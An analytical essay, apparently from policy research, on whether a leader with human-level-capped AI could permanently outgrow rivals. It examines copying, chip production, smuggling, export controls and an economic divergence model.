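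Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. The country might make that effort if a small group seized power, or if it was part of a bloc of democracies that extended today's export controls on chips to AI itself. A compute lead does not particularly help a country organise such an effort.

The historical record on diffusion is mixed. Japan caught up, but according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), income per person in Britain was about five times that in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times today. The gap grew despite two centuries of access to industrial technology. Trammell, interviewed in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, discusses why full automation could end catch-up growth. One plausible reason is that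 cheap labour now attracts investment to poor countries, but would not if machines did the work.

#### Whether the leader could outrun its copiers

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that copying would be too slow to let followers catch up. He made the case in "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage" (2019) and restated it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between four months and three years would matter as much as a 30-year lead did then. Leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much, because they depend on people. By the time a follower had stolen a design and learned to use it, the leader would have replaced it with something better.

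In the review, Kokotajlo also reported a serious mistake in the original argument, which had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. A project that makes all its own discoveries keeps its lead in years, as in the hyperbolic example. But if a project makes only a tenth of the discoveries it uses and takes the rest from public research, most of its speedup comes from work its rivals can also use, and its lead in years shrinks. Kokotajlo now thinks that a small project would struggle to keep its lead, though one doing 30 per cent of the important research might manage it. A country is more likely than a company to do that much.

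The claim about spying is stronger when the leader's AI is smarter, because the follower may then be unable to understand what it has stolen. Under a cap, the follower's AI workers are as capable as the leader's, so they can study a stolen design just as well, and they also work around the clock. The only remaining obstacle is that the follower has fewer of them.

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Before AI, the leader takes 48 months to design each new generation of a product. The follower takes 24 months to copy it, spending 6 on obtaining the product or the plans and 18 on engineering. AI then makes the leader's engineering ten times as fast, cutting each generation to 4.8 months. The follower has a seventh as many AI workers, so its engineering becomes about 4.6 times as fast if λ is 0.4, the value from the pandoc experiment.

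| Case | Months to copy | Generations behind |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side has AI | 24 | 0.5 |
| Only the leader has AI | 24 | 5 |
| Both have capped AI, and obtaining the design still takes 6 months | 10 | 2.1 |
| Both have capped AI, and the follower obtains the design at once | 4 | 0.8 |

So Kokotajlo's argument holds in part. A sevenfold lead in workers does little to slow the copying itself, but the months a follower spends obtaining a design matter much more as the leader speeds up. How many months this takes depends on secrecy. A follower can buy a robot that is on open sale, but might need years to steal a process that never leaves a guarded factory. A leader that has replaced its engineers with AI workers also has fewer people for a foreign spy to recruit.

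Being two generations behind is a serious handicap in some products and a minor one in others. The lag in this example also stays roughly constant, whereas outgrowing the world requires a lag that keeps growing.

### Later splits, and resources in space

Another objection is that outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might refuse to join the original bloc.

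Davidson suggests that they might join anyway, either because they accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, or because they could use AI to make binding promises not to split. Davidson is most convinced that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of it from breaking away. The argument about government works well for the United States or China alone, but it doesn't apply to an alliance. In the 50.5 per cent bloc, the United States would have just under half of the bloc's output, so it could form a majority with any one of its partners and leave the others behind. The smaller members would have good reason to ask for guarantees before cutting ties with everyone else.

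A country might also outgrow the others by taking resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have an enormous advantage. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of the resources in space. If it couldn't, expanding into space would maintain its lead but not increase it.

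### Whether a single firm could do it

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, and judges it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which would give it nearly all the world's cognitive labour once AI labour far exceeded human labour. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before rivals caught up.

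Capping AI at human level makes a monopoly much harder to get. In Davidson's scenario, a company pulls ahead by automating AI research and rapidly improving its models. Under a cap, every company that reaches the permitted level has equally capable AI workers, so pulling ahead would require controlling most of the chips. At the end of 2025, even OpenAI used only 11 to 15 per cent of the chips in operation.

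The AI company also rented nearly all of its chips. If AI workers earned far more than their chips cost to rent, cloud companies would raise the rent when contracts came up for renewal, or keep the chips and run their own AI workers. Google already has the chips and models to do this. Companies further up the supply chain, such as ASML, could also raise their prices. The AI company would keep only the profit that cloud companies and suppliers couldn't take.

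Competition would reduce that profit further. Davidson notes that if several AI companies offer similar services, the firms that supply the factories and machines may capture most of the gains. Capped AI workers are nearly identical across companies, so customers would buy the cheapest. A company could still earn a lot if its software ran workers on much less compute than anyone else's, but only until others matched its efficiency.

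Without a monopoly's profits, buying the physical capital looks hopeless. Davidson puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion and generously supposes that the company has acquired $1 trillion of it. If rivals will catch up in nine months, the company's capital must double about every month to pass $400 trillion, since nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion. Davidson estimates only one doubling a year for the period just after human-level AI. At that rate, the company would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. If everyone else's capital also doubled every year, the company would never catch up.

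Davidson later added a note that the right starting point is the period after a software intelligence explosion, when capital might double fast enough for the company to succeed. A cap that holds AI at human level rules out most of what would make that period different, so the more pessimistic estimate is the better guide here.

A company has one advantage over a country, which is that it can decide as a single actor which sales would help its rivals too much, and refuse them. But unlike a country, it has a government above it. Davidson expects the company to lobby, fight antitrust cases in court and try to make officials dependent on its services, while the government would have strong security reasons to stop any company from building up industrial power on this scale. As a recent example of a government using its power over a company, Binder mentions the temporary export controls that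 the American government imposed on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Losing foreign customers at such short notice would do serious harm to a company that needs the whole world's factories.

The company might try to control the government instead. Kokotajlo imagines a corporation doing this through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, without fighting a war. A cap would not prevent an attempt, since the company could use a million competent AI lobbyists with no more than human-level ability. But a government that can enforce a human-level cap must already be able to inspect the company's data centres and shut down what it finds there, so the company would have trouble hiding an attempt to buy up half the world's industry.

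## Estimating how fast rivals can catch up

A follower can be behind because its models are worse than the leader's, or because it has too few chips to run as many copies. Without a cap, the gap in quality may never close, since the leader keeps improving while the follower tries to catch up. With a cap, the leader has to stop at the permitted level, and a follower six months behind gets there six months later. After that, the leader can be ahead only in how many AI workers it runs and how cheaply it runs them.

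A cap also weakens the link between compute and AI quality. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the compute needed for a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. A country that can't match that growth tends to fall behind in quality as well as quantity. Under a cap, training runs would no longer have to grow, and better methods would let developers reach the same level with less compute each year. Almost any serious developer could eventually afford such a run, and rivals would then compete mainly over chips.

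### How long a lead in quality would last

The lead in quality is already short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind. Having most of the world's chips has therefore not given the United States the best open model. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53.

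Other measurements give longer gaps. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, put the gap at four months, and Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against relying on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. A test that every current model passes shows no gap, however large the real one is. These comparisons also leave out any better model that a lab has not released.

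If a cap were set at the level of the best public models of December 2026, these lags suggest that Chinese developers would reach it between March and July 2027. That is sooner than we would expect from their compute alone. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. If training runs grow 4.2-fold a year, the Chinese lab should be about ten months behind.

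### Copying outputs and stealing weights

Part of the explanation is distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told Congress about an Anthropic report that attributed large-scale distillation campaigns to several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns, which used networks of accounts to hide who was behind them. The American labs now share information to stop such campaigns.

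Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain the progress of Chinese labs, which also publish important research. A cap makes the limits of distillation less important, because the follower only has to match the leader's model, not surpass it. The leader also can't sell AI workers widely without letting customers record what they produce. Better detection of distillation could add some months to the lag, but Chinese labs would still reach the cap through their own research.

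A follower that stole a model's weights, the parameters that training produces, would close the gap in quality at once. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model's weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. But if AI is capped at human level, the theft saves the follower only the few months it would otherwise need to catch up. The follower might also get a model that needs less compute to run, but it would not get any more chips to run it on.

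A developer can have a good model but too few chips. Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an earlier version of its Kimi model, on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own chips. This spreads Moonshot's model, but China gains AI workers only if those organisations use their chips on China's behalf.

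### How many chips China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. The difference in computing power is much larger, because Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has only about half the processing speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

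Much of that output depends on foreign memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips, and China has only begun to produce it in quantity. Before American controls on this memory took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory made in China, and half will use a different, slower type of memory.

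With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. On the same basis, its share would be about 0.5 per cent in 2026, so it would double in two years. The earlier 4 per cent figure is not limited to Chinese memory, so the difference between it and the 1 per cent figure does not show a decline in Chinese manufacturing. Memory bandwidth is often the better measure for running AI workers, and by that measure Huawei's share would rise from 1.4 to 3.2 per cent.

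As China makes more memory, the main obstacle becomes the chips themselves. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it has nearly 200 times as much compute overall. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 the memory gap will fall to 11-fold and the gap in compute per gigabyte will rise to 9-fold, leaving an overall gap of about 100-fold.

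Huawei's chips are weaker because its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines. SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which raises costs and spoils more chips. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's new chips. A Shenzhen laboratory has built a prototype of the advanced machine, according to reporting that Chan cites, but commercial use is probably years away. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits, though not in an AI chip until 2030, about two years after Nvidia. It already links thousands of weak chips into single systems, which makes them more useful for large jobs but does not add to its total computing power.

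Epoch AI also worked out an optimistic case in which China makes 18 times as much high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which would require its output to roughly double every year from now on. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to grow at about that rate until 2028, so Huawei would only keep pace until Nvidia's growth slowed. Even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, it would still produce about seven times as much as Huawei in 2030.

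Other Chinese companies also make AI chips. Cambricon, for example, plans to deliver 500,000 this year. But even if these companies together matched Huawei's 2026 output, China's total would still be less than a tenth of Nvidia's, and the United States also has Google's chips.

### How many it can smuggle

China makes only some of the chips it has. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, and the upper end would be more than half.

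The range is wide because most smuggling leaves no record. Epoch AI estimated the flow in two ways. For one estimate, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations reported as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. For the other, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each might sell. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but both rely on guesses about sales that nobody observed.

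Smuggling also seems to be growing. By the same estimates, it tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Nanos and colleagues believe that 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If those chips provide as much compute per megawatt as OpenAI's fleet, they amount to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI notes that over 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

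Smuggling on this scale can narrow the compute gap between the two countries but is unlikely to close it. Huawei could also smuggle high-bandwidth memory for its own chips. If it smuggled ten times as much in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could provide, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still rise to only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

### Electricity, construction and money

China is strong in most of what a data centre needs apart from chips. McGuire, who argues for keeping export controls, considers China equal or superior to the United States in electricity generation, data, research talent and algorithms. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* also cites China's vast production capacity and its protected home market, which gives Chinese firms enough customers to cut costs and pay for larger factories.

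Extra electricity can only partly make up for inferior chips. Huawei's Horinger site gets about half as much compute per megawatt as OpenAI's fleet. If that is typical, China would need about twice as much power as the United States to run the same amount of compute. It might be able to generate that much power, but it doesn't have enough chips to use it.

American cloud companies also invest about seven times as much in data centres as Chinese ones, and Goldman Sachs expects this to rise to nine times by 2027. McGuire attributes most of the difference to a chip shortage, since a Chinese company has little reason to build a data centre it can't fill with chips. If so, Chinese investment could rise quickly once chips were available. China's advantage in energy and construction would then start to matter, especially if the United States had trouble finding power for its data centres.

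### American export controls at the end of 2026

The United States has banned exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules many times since. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, by far the most powerful AI chip that American firms could then sell to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) lists the conditions. Exporters must certify, for example, that sales will not delay American orders and that total shipments to China will not exceed 50 per cent of equivalent shipments to American users, which is a generous limit. McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in a year. Their combined processing speed would be more than three times that of everything Huawei will make in 2026.

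Renting chips abroad used to be an easy way around the ban, and ChinaTalk estimates that it provided more than a third of the compute available to Chinese organisations at the end of 2025. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this loophole. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to only about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

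The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies, and makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips manufactured abroad. It rescinds most of a 2025 rule that would have set up a worldwide licensing system, including that rule's export category for model weights. For capped AI, it is sensible to tighten control over chips and drop a control on models, because rivals would soon have equally good models anyway.

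The early effects were large. Nanos and colleagues describe reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants have been trying to sell their chips. If China lost all its rented compute and Americans took it over, the American lead in usable compute at the end of 2025 would have been about 10 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. The rule might achieve much less, since it is open for comment until 19 January 2027 and, as Nanos and colleagues point out, Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

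### Whether controls can hold the lead

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares two policies. In one, the United States makes deals with China and lets Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each policy has two outcomes, depending on how well China expands its chip production. The last column of the table converts each ratio into years, assuming compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

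| American policy | Chinese chip production | US lead in compute in 2030 | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | Expands well | 3 to 1 | 1.2 |
| Deals with China | Expands poorly | 5 to 1 | 1.8 |
| Strict enforcement | Expands well | 5 to 1 | 1.8 |
| Strict enforcement | Expands poorly | 17 to 1 | 3.1 |

If Chinese production expands equally well under either policy, strict enforcement always gives the larger lead. Opponents of controls dispute that assumption. Chan argues that controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run, because they pushed the government and industry into a national effort to replace foreign suppliers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly argues that tighter controls would accelerate China's self-reliance and that selling to China keeps it dependent. If strict enforcement makes Chinese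 production expand well and deals keep it small, the lead in 2030 is 5 to 1 under either policy. Under the deals, however, China would depend on compute that the United States could later withdraw.

The evidence that controls drive Chinese production is mixed. Chinese chips supplied 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had 90 per cent or more before 2023. Some of that rise would have happened even if Chinese factories had made no progress, because blocking imports raises the domestic share of the remaining market. In 2014, long before the chip ban, China set out to lead the world in chipmaking, and Rhodium Group expects it to keep pursuing self-reliance even if American policy is inconsistent. Selling China more chips might therefore slow the effort only a little. Judging by Epoch AI's forecasts, Huawei is more likely to expand production poorly than well,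 which favours enforcement.

Export controls also cost American firms money. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that if the whole chip industry broke completely with China, American firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year, leaving them less to spend on research. Firms in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan would pick up much of this business, and Chinese firms would gain about $9 billion. The loss from controls on AI chips alone should be smaller, at least while Nvidia can barely meet American demand and can sell to Americans the chips it doesn't sell to China.

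A cap makes controls more valuable to the leader, because compute is the leader's main remaining advantage. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made a similar point about uncapped AI. It predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year and advised Washington to worry less about benchmarks and more about using its lead in chips. Chinese models took longer than that to get close, but the lead in chips has lasted better than the lead in models. Controls can't make that lead permanent, because they slow China's growth in compute only as long as the United States and its allies keep enforcing them and China can't make the missing machines and memory itself.

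### How exposed the leader is

The United States' lead in compute depends largely on foreign factories. Taiwan has 92 per cent of the world's capacity for making the most complex logic chips, according to ITIF (2025), while the American share was zero in 2022. TSMC has since begun to build in Arizona, but the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that only one of six planned factories is operating, and nearly all advanced AI chips still go through Taiwan for packaging.

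A war over Taiwan would therefore stop most new chips from reaching the United States, but the chips already in American data centres would keep running. At the end of 2025, the United States had about 14.4 million H100-equivalents and China had 2 million. If war had begun then, and the United States added nothing while China added 1 million a year, the American lead would fall from 7.2 times China's total to 2.9 times after three years and 2.1 times after five. China would need more than 12 years to catch up. This estimate ignores chips wearing out, which would hurt the side with more old chips. It also assumes that Chinese factories could keep working through a war, although they too use foreign equipment.

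The wider economic damage would probably be worse for China. Epoch AI used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. A war over Taiwan would cut China's output by 11 per cent in the first year and America's by 6.6 per cent, according to an estimate in Insurance Journal (2026). South Korea would lose 23 per cent and Japan 14.7 per cent, so the American bloc as a whole would lose a larger share of its output than the United States alone.

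The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* reaches the opposite conclusion about chip materials. China generally depends less on foreign suppliers than the United States does, it finds, although China relies heavily on Brazil, Myanmar and Thailand. Both findings can be right, because a country may need few foreign materials to make chips and still have an economy that would suffer badly without foreign chips. For the compute lead, the materials may matter more. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that China supplies more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use and has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make chips. More factories in Arizona would reduce American dependence on Taiwan but would still need the rare earths.

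## Judging whether a temporary economic lead becomes permanent

Rivals erode a lead by copying and by building their own chips, but the leader earns more and can spend some of the money on extending the lead. The lead becomes permanent if the leader extends it faster than rivals erode it. In the RAND study, Sytsma models this contest with equations for two economies, a leader and a follower, and works out when the gap between them closes and when it keeps growing. Sytsma had uncapped AI in mind, but most of the equations apply equally to capped AI.

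### The gaps and how they change

Sytsma follows four gaps between the two economies:

- Technology (Δx) is how much an hour of work produces, whether a person or an AI does it.
- Deployment (Δz) is how much AI labour the economy uses for each human worker.
- Hardware (Δh) is the capacity to run AI.
- Capital (Δκ) is the stock of other machines and buildings for each human worker.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. Zero means parity, 0.7 a twofold lead, 2 a sevenfold lead and 4.6 a hundredfold lead. The gap in income per human worker is

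Δy = 0.3Δκ + 0.7(Δx + Δz)

China employs about 4.6 times as many people as the United States, so a hundredfold American lead in income per worker would be about a 22-fold lead in total output.

Three equations give the yearly change in technology, deployment and hardware:

Change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

Change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × (any excess of Δz over Δh)

Change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

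The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start. They fade after three months to two years, so a permanent lead has to come from the other terms.

| Parameter | What it measures | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast the technology gap shrinks (below zero) or grows (above zero) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | How quickly research goes out of date; forecasts of an intelligence explosion |
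| λz | How fast the deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
| β | How much a deployment lead speeds up technology | 0 to 1 | No evidence |
| ρ | How much a technology lead speeds up deployment | 0 to 1 | No evidence |
| μ | How much an income lead speeds up hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Today's cloud spending; wartime mobilisation |
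| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | No evidence |

In this model, hardware only limits how much AI can be deployed. Unused chips add nothing to income, so a compute lead matters only once the leader uses the chips.

Sytsma models both fast and slow investment. If investors respond quickly, the capital gap jumps to match the leader's higher productivity, and the income gap becomes Δx + Δz. If they respond slowly, the capital gap moves only 7 to 12 per cent of the way towards the income gap each year. Slow investment delays the growth of an income gap but can't stop it if the gaps in technology and deployment are already widening.

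### Two ways to diverge without an intelligence explosion

The simplest case in which a gap causes its own further growth is a positive λx, which Sytsma equates with an intelligence explosion. But the gaps can also grow when λx is negative.

One way is through deployment. The leader learns from the AI it runs and improves its technology, and better technology makes it worthwhile to run more AI. Suppose the deployment gap is 1. Learning then sustains a technology gap of β/|λx|, the level at which new learning balances what the follower catches up on. That technology gap in turn sustains a deployment gap of βρ/(λxλz). If this is more than 1, the deployment gap comes back larger than it started, and both gaps keep growing. The condition for divergence is therefore

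βρ > λxλz

This holds only while the leader has enough hardware. Once hardware limits deployment, the leader has to spend some of its extra income on chips, which let it run more AI, improve its technology and earn still more. A hardware gap of 1 again sustains a technology gap of β/|λx|. The hardware gap keeps growing if the reinvested income outweighs the rate at which hardware leads fade, which gives

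βμ > λx(λh + μ)

With slow investment, Sytsma's longer stability conditions reduce to the same threshold.

Sytsma's illustrative cases can be used to check both conditions.

| Case | βρ | λxλz | βμ | λx(λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.063 | 0.0005 | 0.060 |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The development flywheel diverges on both tests, even though leads in technology, deployment and hardware all fade at 20 per cent a year. When hardware is the binding constraint, the log gap doubles about every 4.5 years. Each doubling squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then 16-fold, then 256-fold.

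The stable gap's deployment loop would diverge if hardware were plentiful (0.08 against 0.023), but the hardware ceiling prevents this (0.010 against 0.015). The gap then closes by only about 2 per cent a year, so half of it remains after some 32 years. A lead can therefore fail Sytsma's test for permanence and still last for decades.

#### A sevenfold compute lead in Sytsma's equations

In the earlier example with 100 million agents, AI workers multiply the American labour supply by 2.9 and China's by 1.06, so the United States starts with a 2.7-fold lead in deployment. The table uses that lead together with a 7.2-fold lead in hardware, equal technology, fast investment and no further head start. It shows the ratio of American to Chinese income per worker that comes from AI, excluding any earlier difference.

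| Case | At the start | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.02 |
| Stable gap | 2.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Development flywheel | 2.7 | Over 100 | Meaningless |

In the flywheel case, the gap grows past a hundredfold in about three years, and by year 20 the equations give a ratio more than 30 digits long, which no real economy could produce. The same compute lead can disappear, persist or grow explosively depending on the parameters. The cases differ most in β and ρ, for which Sytsma had no evidence.

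### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 500 times for each combination of four head-start lengths and two investment speeds, or 4,000 times in all. Because the parameters are so uncertain, Sytsma drew each one at random from its range, with every value equally likely. The longest and strongest head start produced a sevenfold lead, about the size of the American lead in compute.

About 20 per cent of the runs converged. In 2,024 runs, or just over half, the income gap reached a hundredfold within 20 years. A leader that starts level with the follower has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades to open such a gap. Sytsma notes that with a hundredfold gap, if both invested 10 per cent of their income in AI hardware, the leader's hardware budget for one year would equal ten years of the follower's entire output.

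A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs converged. With fast investment, lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 per cent, while the share that converged stayed between 20 and 22 per cent.

Of the 2,024 extreme runs, 1,942 (96 per cent) had an intelligence explosion. The hardware loop accounted for 80 of the others and the deployment loop for 2. The deployment loop rarely produced an extreme run on its own because growing deployment soon used up the available hardware. According to Sytsma's summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

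#### Taking only the runs that fit a cap

If a cap rules out an intelligence explosion, only the runs with λx below zero are relevant. Sytsma did not report these separately, but we can estimate their number. Values of λx range from −0.30 to 0.50, and three-eighths of that range is below zero, so about 1,500 of the 4,000 runs should have a negative λx. These must include all the convergent runs, because a positive λx breaks both conditions for convergence. The table combines these estimates with the published counts.

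| Outcome after 20 years | λx below zero (about 1,500 runs) | λx above zero (about 2,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Converging | 844 (56%) | None |
| Diverging, gap below a hundredfold | About 570 (38%) | About 560 (22%) |
| Gap of a hundredfold or more | 82 (5%) | 1,942 (78%) |

On this reading, a cap makes an extreme gap about 14 times rarer. It does much less to prevent divergence, since 44 per cent of the capped runs were still diverging after 20 years, though most were diverging slowly.

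These percentages are shares of parameter draws and should not be read as probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. If Sytsma had set the upper limit for λx at 0.10 instead of 0.50, λx would have been negative in three quarters of the runs instead of three eighths, and the simulations as a whole would have looked far less alarming.

The size of the slower gaps is also unclear. Sytsma gives an average of 1.3-fold for runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold. But lowering the threshold to 50-fold would reportedly raise the share of runs counted as extreme by about one percentage point, or some 40 runs. Those 40 would bring the mean for the slower runs to at least 2.7-fold, so the 1.3 may be a median.

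### Whether a cap really keeps λx below zero

The case for leaving out positive values is that Sytsma based them on AI improving AI. The upper limit draws on Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). That paper estimates that software progress doubles the effective compute of a given set of chips about every six months, or 1.4 log points a year, and that automated research could make this three to six times as fast. Sytsma took a fourfold speed-up (which adds three times the original rate) and assumed that half of software progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays out of the follower's reach. That gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5.

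This derivation is questionable even without a cap. If the leader's technology improves faster by a fixed amount, the log gap grows by the same amount every year, which is what φ describes. A positive λx is the stronger claim that this yearly increase gets larger as the gap grows.

However, Δx covers technology across the whole economy, not just AI quality. Capped AI researchers could invent better instruments, materials and robots, which could speed up later research without any AI becoming smarter than a person. In Davidson and colleagues' model, this feedback can be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the leader kept enough of the gains to itself, λx could be positive under a cap.

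The reading also leaves out efficiency gains. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic efficiency could keep accelerating even if a hard ceiling stopped capabilities from rising. In Sytsma's equations, the growing number of capped AI workers would make the deployment gap self-reinforcing, so λz would be positive. But λz is negative in every run, so the simulations never test the kind of explosion that a cap is most likely to leave possible.

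Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency is improving only just fast enough to feed on itself in this way, though this estimate is very uncertain. Cutting the return on efficiency research by about 6 per cent would rule out an intelligence explosion in the model, but a cap on ability does not directly limit efficiency.

A lead in the number of researchers may also produce a gap that lasts but doesn't keep growing. Suppose the leader's extra AI researchers add 5 per cent a year to its technology relative to the follower's, and the follower closes 14 per cent of the gap each year. The gap settles at 0.05/0.14, or 0.36, a 1.4-fold lead. It lasts as long as the leader keeps its extra researchers. Epoch AI explains that how much they add each year depends on how well research can be divided among many workers. Sytsma's simulations leave out this case too, because φ always fades after two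 years at most.

### How strong the loops are likely to be

For capped AI, the result depends mostly on β, the effect of deployment on technology. The values Sytsma draws for β average 0.5. At that value, a country with 2.7 times its rival's deployment would increase its technology lead by about 65 per cent a year before any catching up by the rival, a rate far outside ordinary experience of economic growth.

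Research on productivity suggests a much lower value for β. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for the American economy, 1 per cent more research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32 per cent. In Sytsma's equations, a lasting deployment gap eventually produces a technology gap β/|λx| times as large. If AI workers improve technology only by doing research, and research effort rises in proportion to deployment, β can be at most 0.32 times |λx|. With λx at −0.15, the limit is about 0.05, a tenth of Sytsma's average.

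Putting this limit into the hardware condition removes λx and leaves

1.32μ > |λh|

If hardware leads fade at 0.10 a year, the slowest rate in Sytsma's range, the hardware loop diverges only if μ exceeds 0.076, near the level Sytsma associates with wartime mobilisation. If they fade at 0.235 a year, the middle of the range, μ has to exceed 0.18, well above Sytsma's maximum. Current cloud spending is about 0.4 per cent of world output, close to the bottom of Sytsma's range for μ, so the loop probably wouldn't diverge at or near today's level of investment. Learning from using AI, rather than from research, would raise β and make divergence easier, but nobody has measured how much of this learning there is.

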